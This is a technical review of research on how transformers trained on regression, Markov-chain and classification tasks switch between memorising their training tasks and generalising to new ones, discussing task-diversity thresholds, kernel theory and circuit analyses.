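Several other assumptions separate the theorem from a trained transformer. The model has only one layer and no feed-forward parts, and its training loss counts only the final prediction. The best weights for n stored prompts come from a formula instead of gradient descent. As a result, without a penalty the error rises to a sharp peak when n is about D², the number of weights, and falls again beyond it. The paper finds that the number of prompts at the peak also grows in proportion to D² in small softmax transformers. The regression runs described earlier drew fresh prompts at every step, so they had no fixed set to fit exactly. The paper also describes some steps in its derivations as heuristic and supports them with simulations.

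Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, use the same limit but extend the calculation to tasks that vary more in some directions than in others. They also allow the training and test tasks to have different covariance matrices. Their formula splits the error on new tasks into two parts. The first depends on the test tasks only through their overall size, and the second measures how badly the test tasks' directions match what the layer could learn from the M training tasks.

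In one experiment by Letey and colleagues, with D = 120, the variance of the training tasks falls evenly from the strongest direction to the weakest. When the test tasks come from the same distribution, the error falls as M grows. When the test tasks point in a direction that matches the training distribution poorly, more training tasks can raise the error. So even in this simple layer, more training tasks help only by improving the layer's estimate of how tasks vary, and a better estimate for the training tasks can make predictions on the test tasks worse. Letey and colleagues report that their measure of alignment also predicts the errors of nonlinear transformers.

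### Replacing the tasks with a matching Gaussian

Turnbull and Simon make the role of the tasks' covariance explicit. They replace dMMSE's prior with the Gaussian that has the same mean m and covariance C as the M training tasks. Since the likelihood is also Gaussian, the posterior mean is

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²C⁻¹)⁻¹ (Xᵀy + σ²C⁻¹m).

Setting m to zero and C to the identity gives ridge. The new rule is therefore ridge with the mean and covariance of the training tasks instead of those of the distribution that generated them.

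This rule is also the best linear rule for the original M tasks. If an estimate of w must be a linear function of the targets y, plus a constant, for any given inputs, then its expected squared error depends on the prior only through the mean and covariance of w. Two priors that share these therefore have the same best linear rule, and for the Gaussian prior that rule is the posterior mean above, which is already linear in y. A learner that minimises its training loss but can use the targets only linearly would arrive at this formula, even if it were not trained to do well on new tasks.

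The two-task example shows how much this rule can differ from dMMSE. The tasks +1 and −1 have mean 0 and variance 1, so their matching Gaussian is the standard Gaussian and the rule is exactly ridge. For one example with x = 1, it gives 0.8y, the best straight-line approximation to dMMSE's tanh(4y) on the training prompts. The two columns of the earlier table differ only because of features of the task set beyond its mean and covariance.

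For random tasks, m and C are close to the values of the generating distribution when M is large. Turnbull and Simon give the error of each entry as about 1/√M. The error of the covariance over all directions at once is larger, about √(D/M). In the usual approximation from random matrix theory, the variance of the task set ranges from (1 − √(D/M))² to (1 + √(D/M))² depending on the direction, instead of being 1 in every direction. The next table applies this to D = 8 and shows how far the rule's estimate falls short of the true w in the direction with the smallest variance after 15 evenly spread examples.

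| Tasks (M) | Smallest and largest variance | Shortfall in the weakest direction |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.09 and 2.9 | 16% |
| 64 | 0.42 and 1.8 | 4% |
| 256 | 0.68 and 1.4 | 2.4% |
| 2¹⁴ | 0.96 and 1.04 | 1.7% |
| ridge | 1 and 1 | 1.6% |

A learner that kept only the mean and covariance of its tasks would be close to ridge from a few dozen tasks onwards, whereas dMMSE needs about 2²⁴ tasks. If the number of tasks M is no greater than the dimension D, the covariance is singular. The learner then places an infinite penalty on departures from the mean in directions the tasks don't span, so its estimate there stays at the mean whatever the examples are. The same transition occurs in linear attention.

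It also suggests that M = D might correspond to the number of tasks from which a transformer can generalise early in training, rather than the much higher number at which extra training no longer makes it memorise. In both sets of training runs with eight-dimensional tasks, a clear detour towards ridge began at about 16 tasks, and there was little or none with 8 or fewer. The matching Gaussian starts to be useful for new tasks at about the same point. The agreement is rough, and no theorem connects the two thresholds.

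### A learner with fixed features

The replacement of the prior only relates two formulas, so Turnbull and Simon analyse kernel regression to connect it to training. A kernel is a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, and kernel regression predicts the target of a new input by combining the training targets according to these similarities. Here each input is a whole prompt, written as a vector of (D + 1)K + D numbers. The kernel depends only on the lengths of two such vectors and the angle between them, so nothing about the regression tasks is built into it. Unlike a transformer, kernel regression doesn't learn new features of the prompt during training.

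Existing theory splits the function that the data support into components, and says that kernel regression learns the components with the largest eigenvalues first. Here that function is dMMSE, since it is the average target given the prompt. Turnbull and Simon find that the components come roughly in order of their degree as polynomials of the numbers in the prompt.

At degree 1, the learner multiplies the query by the average training task. At degree 3, it adds a term built from Σ_k y_k x_k and the query, the same crude regression that linear attention performs. Even degrees contribute nothing because of a symmetry. Higher odd degrees add finer details of the task set's shape, which statisticians describe by cumulants. The first two cumulants are the mean and covariance, the third measures asymmetry, and the fourth, related to kurtosis, mainly measures how heavy the tails are. The complete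 third cumulant first matters at degree 5 and the fourth at degree 7.

A Gaussian has no cumulants beyond the second, so the components of degree 5 and above that depend on higher cumulants exist only because the task set is finite. The kernel learner acquires these components late, and its loss on new tasks falls until they begin to pull its estimates towards the stored tasks. Generalisation is therefore transient even without competition between two mechanisms or the explicit complexity penalty in the free-energy argument. Linear attention cannot express components above degree 3, so it stops where the kernel learner's generalising phase ends.

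Turnbull and Simon estimate that the degree-3 term requires about K²D²/2 training prompts, because roughly that many less useful quadratic functions have larger eigenvalues. The estimate is best read as describing how the number of prompts grows with K and D. For one of their fitted models, with D = 4, K = 4 and 8 tasks, it gives 128 prompts, but the model needed about 4,000 to beat dMMSE on new tasks.

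Their kernel experiments agree closely with the predicted curves up to 50,000 prompts, but memorising requires far more. To reach it, they used random feature networks, which freeze the first layer's random weights and train only the layer on top. With eight tasks in four dimensions, the network's error on new tasks fell below dMMSE's between 100,000 and a million prompts, and began to rise again at around 10 million.

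Another run used only four tasks in three dimensions. Turnbull and Simon adjusted them to have mean zero and equal variance in every direction, which places them at the corners of a regular tetrahedron. The network learned to solve new tasks almost perfectly and had not begun to memorise after roughly 800 million prompts. Four suitably chosen tasks can therefore be enough for a network to learn to solve new ones, though this result comes from a single run. But each prompt contained 96 examples, so crude regression was already accurate on the four tasks themselves and memorising could lower the loss only slightly.

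Turnbull and Simon also repeated the experiment of Raventós and colleagues with random feature networks, for M from 1 to 1,024 at D = 8. Networks trained on up to 4 tasks did no better than dMMSE on new tasks, and those trained on more came closer to ridge as M rose to about 64. Turnbull and Simon stopped each run once its error on new tasks was close to the value predicted for the degree-3 solution, and they estimate that learning the next terms would take at least a hundred times more data. The results resemble the familiar change with task diversity, but they only show how good this early solution is at each M, so they can't show where memorising stops.

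The theory of the learning order is less secure than the formula for the matching Gaussian, which follows in one step from Bayes' rule. Turnbull and Simon assume Gaussian inputs and a kernel in which each higher degree matters much less than the one before. They check their approximate components numerically for several kernels but only sketch a proof. A transformer violates the theory's basic assumption that the prompt is one undifferentiated list, because attention treats inputs, targets and positions differently. It also learns features, so it need not learn polynomials in order of degree.

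There is direct evidence that transformers don't stop at the degree-3 term. That term recovers only a fraction K/(K + D + 1) of the true task on average, or 64% for 16 examples in eight dimensions. Transformers at their turning point do much better, and Panwar and colleagues found one that matched ridge at every prompt length. Such a network must compute something like ridge's matrix inverse, which involves terms of much higher degree in the inputs. If its solution is a truncated dMMSE, it is truncated in the statistics of the tasks, as in the matching Gaussian, rather than in polynomial degree. Turnbull and Simon conjecture that networks that learn features often acquire a useful degree-5 term earlier than the kernel does.

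### Changing the shape of a transformer's task set

If a transformer memorises by using the higher cumulants of its tasks, removing those cumulants should delay memorising even when M stays the same. Turnbull and Simon tested this with the 12-layer transformers described earlier, which all had 256 training tasks. They adjusted each task set to have mean zero and equal variance in all directions, so the matching Gaussian was the standard one and the corresponding rule was exactly ridge.

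The first kind of set consisted of Gaussian draws with only this adjustment. The other two kinds were symmetric, containing −w for every w, which removes all odd cumulants, including the third. The researchers reduced the fourth cumulant to 30% of its initial value in one symmetric kind and removed it almost completely in the other.

The transformers first approached ridge. Those trained on the adjusted Gaussian draws then began to memorise earliest, those trained on task sets with a reduced fourth cumulant began later, and those trained on task sets without one were still generalising when training ended. The task sets' dMMSE predictors differed too little on new tasks to explain this.

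The comparison between the two symmetric sets is the cleanest, because the Gaussian set also has a third cumulant. It is good evidence that the number of tasks is not the only factor, and that a transformer is sensitive to the statistics that matter in the kernel theory. Turnbull and Simon conclude that what matters is how Gaussian the tasks are, "not how many there are". That is too strong, because the experiment used only one value of M, and with random draws M determines how Gaussian the set looks.

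The runs were also short. Each network saw 19.2 million prompts (64 per step for 300,000 steps), about a seventh of the number in the original regression experiments. A task set without a fourth cumulant still has higher ones, and the theory predicts that the network will eventually use them. A later section covers a different test of this account, using a task distribution that isn't Gaussian to begin with, such as the Laplace distribution.

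### How much data each solution needs

The kernel theory explains the order of learning but doesn't give a simple rule for how long the generalising phase lasts. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* derives such a rule for the urn tasks of Wurgaft and colleagues, with topics in place of urns and words in place of balls. Each topic is a list of probabilities for the V words in a vocabulary, drawn uniformly from all such lists. Each document contains T words drawn independently from one of M fixed topics, and the model predicts the next word.

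The generalising predictor counts words. After t words, it gives word a the probability

(number of times a has occurred + 1)/(t + V),

which doesn't depend on the M topics. The memorising predictor weights the M stored topics by how well they explain the words so far and averages them, as dMMSE does. It needs a context of only about log M words to recognise a topic, while the counting rule has to estimate V probabilities from scratch.

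Suppose that a learner has n training documents. To memorise, it has to estimate M lists of V − 1 free probabilities. A classical result says that an ideal Bayesian learner pays, in extra loss per word, half the number of unknown parameters divided by the number of observations. Here that is

M(V − 1)/(2nT).

The extra loss becomes small once the number of training words, nT, is well above MV. No learner can do better on average over random topics.

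The counting rule is simpler. Apart from its normalisation, it is a linear function of the word counts. A learner that has to find such a function among all linear maps from V counts to V predictions has about V² parameters to estimate, at a cost of V²/(2nT) per word. The rule is worth learning when this cost is below the gain G that it offers over guessing all words equally. That happens when

n > V²/(2TG),

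and M does not appear in the condition. The generalising predictor therefore comes first if M is well above V/(2G). The amount of data at which the memorising predictor takes over grows in proportion to M, while the start of the window stays where it is.

One case in the paper has a vocabulary of 32 words, 512 topics and documents of 128 words, which makes G about 0.23. The counting rule should then appear at around 17 documents and the memorising predictor at around 128. Doubling the number of topics would raise the second figure to 256 and leave the first unchanged. Both figures indicate only roughly where the switches happen.

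The paper tests these scales on one-block transformers trained on corpora of different sizes. Their loss curves on training topics, plotted against nT/(MV), coincide for different vocabularies and numbers of topics and approach the optimum at the predicted rate. Loss on new topics first falls at a corpus size that doesn't depend on M, then rises when nT reaches about MV. The theory has no constants to fit, unlike Wurgaft and colleagues' formula for the same family of tasks. The transformers also need much less data than a standard method that reconstructs topics from word statistics, whose data requirement grows with the square of M.

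The derivation is stronger for memorising than for the counting rule. The memorising half follows from a theorem about an ideal learner that knows M and V and uses its data perfectly. The counting-rule half assumes that a network searches among linear maps, and the paper describes applying this argument to transformers as unproven. A softmax transformer isn't restricted to linear maps, and gradient descent doesn't have to consider that smaller family first. The agreement with the experiments supports the assumption but doesn't explain why it would hold.

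We can count parameters similarly in regression. The matrix A of linear attention has D² entries and a set of M tasks has MD, so the generalising rule has fewer parameters when M exceeds D. This again agrees with a detour that starts at around 16 tasks in eight dimensions.

The count predicts that the detour ends much earlier than it does, because regression networks leave ridge only long after their training targets outnumber the parameters of their task sets. The two kinds of experiment limit the learner in different ways. In the topic experiments, the network is short of data, because the corpus is fixed, the network can pass over it repeatedly, and the researchers search for the best training settings at each size. The regression networks received new prompts at every step, so they had plenty of data but too few training steps to build a predictor that uses it. None of these theories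 yet calculates how many steps a softmax transformer needs to do so.

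## Would longer training always bring back the memorising predictor?

With an intermediate number of tasks, a network that resembles ridge early in training later moves towards dMMSE. With enough tasks, the regression networks described so far still behaved like ridge when training ended. More training might have moved them to dMMSE, in which case the task diversity threshold mainly reflects how long the researchers trained. Or they might have stayed at ridge however long training lasted, which would make the threshold a true phase transition.

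Raventós and colleagues argue that there is a true transition, which Wurgaft and colleagues dispute. The free-energy argument, the time-to-memorisation formula and the topic model all predict that the memorising predictor eventually takes over at every finite M, so a true transition would count against all three.

### Runs of two million steps

Raventós and colleagues tested whether their networks were undertrained. They trained their small network, whose threshold lies between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks, for 500,000 steps and, in separate runs, for 2 million, with 512 prompts per step. A 2-million-step run uses about a billion prompts, or 250,000 per task when there are 2¹² tasks. In runs of both lengths, the learning rate rose for the first 250,000 steps and then fell steadily to zero by the end.

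With fewer tasks, the distance from ridge on new tasks falls to a minimum and then rises as the network approaches dMMSE. Up to 2¹⁰ tasks, the step t* at which the minimum occurs mostly follows a power law,

t* ∝ M^0.47,

so doubling the number of tasks delays the turn by about 39%. Beyond 2¹⁰ tasks there is no turn, and the distance keeps falling until the last of the 2 million steps. If the power law had continued, a network with 2¹² tasks would have turned less than twice as late as one with 2¹⁰, and well before training ended. Raventós and colleagues conclude that networks on the two sides of the threshold learn in different ways, and that undertraining alone doesn't explain the difference.

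They also have evidence that I find more persuasive than the power law. Networks above the threshold have nearly the same learning curves as a network that gets a new task for every prompt, and they end about as close to ridge. That network has no finite task set to memorise, so if the others had moved far towards dMMSE, their curves should have diverged from its curve.

The break in the power law is weaker evidence, because the law might not have continued anyway. Its exponent also depends on the training setup. Carroll and colleagues found an 11.6-fold delay for 16 times as many tasks, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.88. Counting steps is also questionable while the learning rate is rising, because later steps change the weights more. If we add up the learning rates instead, the total grows with the square of the number of steps. An exponent of 0.47 then becomes 0.94 for any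 turns in the first 250,000 steps, and 0.88 becomes about 1.8.

Networks could still return slowly to dMMSE even if the threshold stays put when training is four times as long. Suppose, for illustration, that the time to memorise grew with the cube of M, the number of tasks. Training four times as long would then let a network memorise only 1.6 times as many tasks. The experiment could easily miss that shift, because it locates the threshold only to within a factor of two.

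The learning-rate schedule also complicates the answer, because the weights fluctuate less as the rate falls, and this alone can bring a network's predictions closer to ridge. At 2¹¹ tasks, the distance from ridge falls throughout the long run, yet comparing the final networks puts 2¹¹ on the side of the threshold where more data increases the distance. Raventós and colleagues caution that their runs were finite and used a decaying learning rate.

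### Can a network approach both predictors at once?

Wurgaft and colleagues present their contrary result as a refutation. In the main text, they show it for the urn tasks, where relative distance moves slowly towards the memorising predictor even at high task diversity. In an appendix, they repeat the measurement for linear regression, with eight dimensions, prompts of 32 examples and 100,000 training steps.

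In the regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the network's distance from ridge falls throughout training, as Raventós and colleagues would predict. But its distance from dMMSE falls faster, so its relative distance rises. With 64 tasks, the distance from ridge first falls and then grows. Wurgaft and colleagues think the networks trained on more tasks would probably reach the same turning point, though it might take very long training.

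A network can get closer to ridge overall while drifting towards dMMSE, because its predictions can also contain errors unrelated to the difference between the two predictors. In the invented example below, ridge and dMMSE are one unit apart. The first column shows how far the network has moved along the line from ridge to dMMSE, and the second shows its error at right angles to that line.

| Position between ridge (0) and dMMSE (1) | Other error | Distance from ridge | Distance from dMMSE | Relative distance |
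|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 1.03 | 0.24 |
| 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Between the first two rows, the network moves along the line towards dMMSE, but it gets closer to both predictors because its other error shrinks. By the third row, little other error remains, and the distance from ridge has begun to rise. More generally, suppose a network is nearer to ridge than to dMMSE and its Euclidean distances from both are falling. If its relative distance is rising, it must be moving along the line towards dMMSE.

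So a distance from ridge that falls throughout a run doesn't show that the network has stopped drifting towards dMMSE. This weakens the evidence from the long runs, because the claim that networks trained on many tasks never turn towards dMMSE was based on that falling distance. The comparison with unlimited tasks is stronger evidence, but a small drift might not show up in it either, because Raventós and colleagues measure squared distance. Moving a tenth of the way to dMMSE adds only a hundredth of the squared gap between the two predictors.

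Even so, "refutation" is too strong. Wurgaft and colleagues treat a network as past the threshold if it still generalises after 100,000 steps. Raventós and colleagues define the threshold by the direction in which more data moves the network, and even their small network needs more than 2¹¹ (2,048) tasks to cross it. By that definition, networks trained on 256 or 512 tasks could well be below the threshold, where a drift towards dMMSE is expected. A refutation would need to show the same drift in networks above the threshold.

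In Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, generalisation can last indefinitely once the two predictors are nearly identical, but by the earlier estimate this requires around 2²² to 2²⁴ tasks, far more than the measured thresholds.

### What the learning rate changes

Many of the networks that Wurgaft and colleagues trained at a constant learning rate stopped partway to dMMSE. A decaying rate brought some of them closer, but not reliably. Some networks levelled off when trained for longer under conditions that had worked in shorter runs.

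This makes the decaying schedule of Raventós and colleagues harder to interpret. It may have made a return to dMMSE more likely, since decay helped memorising in the runs of Wurgaft and colleagues when it had any effect. It could also have kept the networks at ridge by shrinking the updates before memorising could begin. The two groups used different schedules and networks, so we can't infer from either result what the other group's networks would have done.

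The plateaus also suggest that a network may never settle at either predictor. If it moves away from ridge but stops halfway, more training of the same kind won't necessarily bring it to dMMSE.

### Keeping the data per task constant

*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* seems to support the view that training was too short, because its networks kept retrieving known tasks at 4, 16 and 256 tasks when the amount of data per task was held constant. With a fixed total amount of data, the switch comes at about 32 tasks for the narrowest network and about 390 for the widest. The figures given earlier (two, four and eight tasks, and a switch between five and nine) were exponents, because the paper reports the number of tasks as a power of two.

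The experiment used Markov chains with six states. Three major tasks supplied 90% of the training sequences, and a varying number of minor tasks shared the other 10%, so each minor task received less data as their number grew. In a second series of runs, the minor tasks' combined share grew with their number, so each minor task kept the amount of data it had when there were 64. The table gives the logarithm of the ratio of the network's divergence from the memorising predictor to its divergence from the generalising one. Negative values mean the network is closer to the memorising predictor.

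| Minor tasks | Combined share fixed at 10% | Data per minor task fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −4.15 | −1.28 |
| 16 | −2.99 | −1.63 |
| 64 | −1.45 | −1.45 |
| 256 | +0.90 | −0.56 |

With 256 minor tasks, restoring the data per task is enough to bring the network back to memorising.

The number of tasks probably matters too, although the paper concludes otherwise. Even with constant data per task, the score moves towards zero between 64 and 256 tasks. The series can't continue to 1,024 tasks, because the minor tasks would need more than all of the training data. In the closest possible run, they received 80% of it, and the network generalised, with a score of +1.75. Each task in that run had twice as much data as in the run with 256 tasks and a 10% share, yet the network was further towards generalising. The major tasks' share also fell from 90% to 20%, which confounds the comparison, but the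 result is hard to explain if data per task is the only cause.

The paper's Markov-chain result and the batch-size experiment on regression could both be right, even if Markov chains and regression behaved identically. In the batch-size experiment, more data per task moved networks towards ridge only above the threshold, from 2¹⁵ tasks on. With fewer tasks, more data moved them away from ridge. This agrees with the paper's result, since all its runs with constant data per task had at most 256 minor tasks.

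The paper reports that longer training and greater width both move the switch to a higher number of tasks, but don't remove it. These results are consistent with a limit set by training time and capacity, but they don't show that the limit keeps rising indefinitely. The effect of width was already fading at the largest size, where doubling the width raised the switch from about 315 tasks to 390.

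### Why might a network stay at ridge?

The same question arises for Carroll and colleagues' networks, which keep predicting like ridge regression when trained on 362 or more tasks. They consider four explanations in an appendix but reach no firm conclusion.

The network may lack the capacity to approximate dMMSE well enough. Its approximation must have a lower loss than ridge, and the room for error shrinks as the two predictors' losses converge. Carroll and colleagues don't rule out a capacity limit in their networks, though it would have to take effect at around 256 tasks.

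Limited capacity is also a plausible reason the 2-million-step runs did not memorise more tasks. Raventós and colleagues found that increasing only the width or only the depth of their small network raised its threshold, whereas widening the base network did not. They suggest that capacity limits the small network but not the base one. The long runs used the small network, so their result may reflect its size more than a general limit of longer training.

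The second explanation is too little training, but the timing makes the simplest version of this less likely. Networks turn away from ridge later as M grows, yet with 256 tasks the turn still comes at step 29,700 of 150,000. If the trend continued, a network with 362 tasks would turn at roughly step 35,000 to 40,000, leaving more than 100,000 steps in which to see the change. Undertraining could still be the cause if the delay rises much more steeply near the threshold.

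It's also possible that the network becomes less able to change as training goes on, which Carroll and colleagues call a loss of neuroplasticity. The threshold lies roughly where the turning point would begin to overlap with the late fall in the local learning coefficient (LLC) that nearly all their networks show. They cite Hoogland and colleagues (2024), who found that, in a similar network, many weights in some components collapsed during such a fall, which concentrated the computation in fewer dimensions. A network that reaches its turning point after this collapse might no longer be able to build dMMSE. The evidence is only a rough coincidence in timing, and Carroll and colleagues call it preliminary.

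The last explanation is that gradient descent really differs from Bayesian selection. Even if the network could represent dMMSE, gradient descent might stay at ridge forever because no path it can follow leads to dMMSE. Of the four explanations, this is closest to the true transition that Raventós and colleagues propose.

### Which run would decide between them?

The most direct test would measure how the threshold changes with training time. It would train a single architecture for, say, 1, 4, 16 and 64 times the usual number of steps, with values of M spaced much more closely than a factor of two. If the threshold kept rising, that would suggest that limited training time explains it. If it levelled off, the explanation would more likely be capacity, lost plasticity or gradient descent itself.

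The base network of Raventós and colleagues would be a better choice than the small one, because extra width didn't move its threshold. Its learning rate should stay constant for most of the run, and short side runs from saved checkpoints should lower it. This would separate the effect of longer training from the effect of lowering the rate. The researchers should also train a second version of each network with the same initial weights and inputs but unlimited tasks, and report each network's position between ridge and dMMSE as well as its distance from each predictor.

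If the threshold did level off, a second experiment could test whether limited capacity was the cause. One could train the same architecture to imitate dMMSE's predictions, calculated from the known task vectors. If the network reached a lower loss than ridge on the training tasks, limited capacity couldn't be what keeps other networks at ridge. Failure would be less informative, because the network might be able to represent dMMSE but not learn it this way.

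Researchers could then resume ordinary training of the successful imitator on the same tasks. If it stayed near dMMSE while a network that started from random weights stayed near ridge, the outcome would depend on the starting weights. A return to ridge would be the most surprising result, because gradient descent would be favouring ridge despite its higher loss.

To test for lost plasticity, one could take a network that has long predicted like ridge regression and continue training it on only 64 tasks, a number that a new network memorises easily. If the old network failed to memorise them, or took far longer than a new one, it would have lost some of its ability to change. If it memorised them just as quickly, lost plasticity would probably not explain why it kept predicting like ridge regression when trained on more tasks.

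## Do the same changes occur in tasks other than linear regression?

The experiments most similar to the regression ones replace each vector w with a Markov chain, whose transition matrix lists the probability of each next state given the current one. A network trained on M chains can memorise the matrices or learn a method that works for any chain.

Wurgaft and colleagues' maps show the same changes with M and with training time in their urn and classification tasks, but results outside regression can also differ. With Markov chains, a network can memorise before it generalises, and in classification the memorising predictor may have almost no advantage in training loss.

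### Four predictors for Markov chains

In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on between 4 and 2,048 random Markov chains, most of them with ten states. Each training sequence contained 512 states from one chain. They compared the transformers with two versions of each of the memorising and generalising predictors described earlier, one that counts single states and one that counts transitions.

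The memorising predictors weight the stored chains by how well they fit the sequence, and then average the chains' transition probabilities from the current state. If the predictor uses transitions, the weight of chain i is proportional to

Π_t T_i(s_{t−1} → s_t),

which is the probability that chain i would make these transitions. This is the counterpart of dMMSE. If the predictor uses only single states, the weight is proportional to

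Π_t π_i(s_t),

where π_i(s) is the fraction of time that chain i spends in state s in the long run. This version ignores the order of the states and so needs more of them to recognise a chain. For 128 chains, *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* finds that the first version comes close to its best performance after about 100 states and the second after about 1,000.

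The generalising predictors use no stored chains. The simpler one predicts each state with the frequency it has had in the sequence so far. The better one, the counterpart of ridge, looks only at what followed earlier occurrences of the current state a, and gives state b the probability

(number of transitions from a to b + 1)/(number of transitions from a + 10).

Suppose B makes up 30 of the 200 states so far, and 12 of the 20 transitions from the current state led to B. The simpler predictor gives B a probability of 0.15, and the better one gives it 13/30, or about 0.43.

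Park and colleagues used two tests to tell which predictor a network follows. They shuffled the states in a sequence, which changes the predictions only if the network uses transitions. They also gave the network sequences from a new chain and compared its predictions with the training chains and with an equally large set of fresh chains. If the network memorises, its predictions should be closer to the training chains.

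After 839 training steps, the error on new chains falls slowly as M rises to 64, then drops abruptly. With more than 64 chains, the networks do almost as well on new chains as on seen ones. Longer training has the opposite effect, as in regression. With 64 chains, the network starts to generalise from transitions, then after about 1,000 steps slowly shifts to the memorising predictor that uses transitions.

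Park and colleagues also fitted a weighted average of the four predictors to each network's answers on seen chains, then used the same weights to predict its error on new chains. Wurgaft and colleagues left this kind of test for future work in their own framework. The predictions reproduced the fall and later rise of the error on new chains, which supports the idea that networks blend predictors. However, the weights must be refitted at every checkpoint, so the method doesn't predict when a network will change.

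### Memorising can come first

The order was different in one of Park and colleagues' networks, which was trained on 128 chains and used learned positional embeddings (trained codes for each place in the sequence). This network followed the single-state memorising predictor for a long time, then generalised from transitions, and later began to memorise from transitions.

The order makes sense if the network learns to count single states before it learns to track transitions. With enough chains, switching from memorising with state counts to generalising from transitions lowers the training loss, and memorising with transitions then lowers it again. Regression's two standard predictors, dMMSE and ridge, don't include a cruder memorising predictor like the one based on state counts, which may be why the regression networks went straight to dMMSE or approached ridge first.

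The number of states also matters. With only two states, Park and colleagues almost never saw a network generalise from transitions, even with 2,048 chains. They conclude that a network can easily store such simple chains. A rough estimate like the one for regression suggests another reason. A sequence of 512 states carries only about seven bits of information about a two-state chain, so with a few hundred chains or more, the memorising and generalising predictors give nearly the same predictions, and it is hard to tell which one a network follows.

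### Two boundaries instead of one

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* repeats the experiment with 8 to 1,024 ten-state chains, a million training steps, and sequences of up to 256 states. It finds the following phases.

| Training chains (M) | Order of the predictors during training |
|---|---|
| below about 94 | generalising from single states, memorising from single states, then gradually memorising from transitions |
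| about 94 to 7,000 | generalising from single states, abruptly generalising from transitions, then slowly memorising from transitions |
| above about 7,000 | generalising from single states, then generalising from transitions without leaving it |

Good generalisation first appears at the lower boundary, 94 chains. In regression, this boundary corresponds to the roughly 16 tasks at which networks begin to make a clear detour towards ridge. The upper boundary, above which generalisation lasts, corresponds more closely to the task diversity threshold.

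The upper boundary is much less certain. The researchers measured how long each network generalised before its training loss fell below that of the best generalising predictor, which can happen only if the network memorises to some extent. This time grew with M, and a curve fitted to it rises to infinity at about 7,000 chains. The share of chains that a network memorises, extrapolated separately, reaches zero at about 5,000. The agreement is encouraging, but both numbers are extrapolations, and the researchers acknowledge that a network might still memorise if trained for long enough.

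If the boundary is real, it can't come from the two ideal predictors merging, because each ten-state chain has 90 free probabilities and 7,000 chains are far too few to cover that space. The paper attributes the boundary to limited capacity. In a reduced model of the memorising circuit, the maximum number of chains it could memorise depended strongly on the size of the vector that represents the chain and on the depth of the final layers, which turn this vector into predictions. Removing one hidden layer from them reduced the maximum tenfold. This fits the suspicion that depth limits memorising more than the number of weights does in the two-layer regression networks.

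### What the circuits do

Each phase has its own circuit, a small set of connections that carries out most of the computation. When the network generalises from single states, its first attention layer averages over the whole sequence, and a feed-forward layer turns the average into a prediction. When it memorises from single states, it combines the same average with the current state and retrieves a stored transition matrix.

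Generalising from transitions requires two attention layers. The first copies each state's predecessor into its representation. The second uses these copies to find the states that followed earlier occurrences of the current state, and averages them. Researchers call this pair of layers an induction head. To memorise from transitions, the network also records each state's predecessor, but its second attention layer then averages over all pairs of neighbouring states. The resulting vector identifies the chain, and the last feed-forward layer uses it to produce that chain's probabilities.

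Several experiments provide causal evidence, because the researchers changed something inside the network and observed the effect:

- They replaced the signal on one connection at a time with its average over 512 sequences, and kept the connections whose loss changed the predictions most. After minor adjustments, networks restricted to these connections retained much of their performance.
- They took the vector that identifies the chain from a sequence of chain B and inserted it while the network was reading a sequence of chain A. The network then predicted with chain B's transition matrix.
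- They slowed the learning of the attention to previous states, without changing the network's architecture. The lower boundary roughly doubled.
- They gave the last feed-forward layer the true identity of the chain, which speeds up memorising. The lower boundary rose about tenfold.

The last two results support the paper's claim that the lower boundary depends on which circuit forms first. Slowing the learning tests this claim better, because giving the network the chain's identity also removes the need to infer it. The circuit maps are less general than they may appear, because the researchers traced the generalising circuits in a network trained on 1,024 chains and the memorising circuits in one trained on 32.

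Other evidence is only correlational. Attention patterns change at the same time as the predictions, and the vectors for different chains form increasingly separate clusters during training. Linear decoders fitted to the vectors recover the posterior probabilities of the stored chains better than they recover the sequence's transition statistics. This suggests what information the vectors contain but doesn't show that the network uses it in that form.

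### Labels in the weights or in the prompt

In classification, a prompt lists items with their labels, followed by one item without a label. A network can label that last item by recalling the label from its weights or by copying the label of a matching item in the prompt. Researchers call the first strategy in-weights learning, and in this literature only the second counts as in-context learning. Wurgaft and colleagues identify in-weights learning with the memorising predictor and in-context learning with the generalising one.

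In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) used images of handwritten characters from 1,600 classes, with 20 images per class. Each prompt contained eight labelled images, three of them from the same class as the query. The labels never changed during training, so the model could find the right answer either by using the labels in the prompt or by memorizing the label for each class.

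One test measured in-context learning by randomly relabelling two classes as 0 and 1, so that only the prompt revealed the right label. Another measured in-weights learning by leaving the query's class out of the prompt's examples.

The 12-layer transformers first learned to use the prompt, then gradually lost this ability while their training loss kept falling. Earlier work with the same settings stopped after 500,000 steps, before in-context learning peaked, whereas most of these runs lasted 50 million steps. Increasing the number of classes to 12,800 raised the peak and slowed the decline, but did not prevent it. Adding the same number of images to the original classes helped less, so the number of classes matters separately from the size of the dataset.

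### A race between two ways of learning

*Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) studies a simpler version with one attention layer and a three-layer feed-forward network. Each item was a random 63-dimensional vector with one of two labels. Each prompt contained 100 labelled items drawn from a fixed set of M items, and the query was always a copy of one of those 100.

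With far fewer than 10,000 item-label pairs, the network only memorised the labels, and with far more, it only learned to copy them from the prompt. Near 10,000, the outcome depended on the random initial weights. In about 250 runs, most networks either learned to copy fairly early or had not done so when training ended after about 450,000 steps.

Nguyen and Reddy explain the switch as a race between the attention layer and the feed-forward network. The two contribute separately to the answer, and each learns from whatever error remains. If the feed-forward network memorises the labels first, the attention layer has no error left to learn from, so it doesn't learn to copy.

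The feed-forward network alone could memorise sets of M pairs for M from 500 to 50,000, so lack of capacity does not explain a switch at 10,000. The time it needed to memorise them grew roughly as M^0.7. The time needed to learn copying grew in proportion to N, the number of examples in the prompt, because an untrained attention layer spreads its attention over all of them. Setting the two times equal gives a threshold proportional to N^(1/0.7), or N^1.43. The measured exponent was 1.41, so doubling the prompt length raises the threshold by a factor of about 2.7. This match strongly supports the theory because Nguyen and Reddy measured the 0.7 exponent in separate experiments.

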